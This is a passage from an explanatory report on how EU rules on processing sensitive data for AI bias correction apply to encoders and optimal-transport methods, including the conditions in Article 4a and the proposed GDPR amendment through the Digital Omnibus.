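- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
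- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

These conditions work fairly well for a producer that fits an encoder once, deletes S and passes on only the codes. They work badly for optimal transport, because its map needs S for every new person for as long as the encoder is in use. Deleting S makes it harder to retest the encoder after the population changes, and the ban on access by other parties seems to rule out giving the labelled data to an outside auditor.

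Article 4a covers only bias detection and correction. A company that wants to learn what reveals its users' religion purely to hide it from attackers needs another legal basis, such as explicit consent, even if it would build the same encoder for either purpose.

A separate proposal to amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, may bring more changes. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, it would add a new ground for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI. The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Under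 that definition, a code that hides S but still relates to an identifiable borrower remains personal data, and the bank that receives it must treat it as such.
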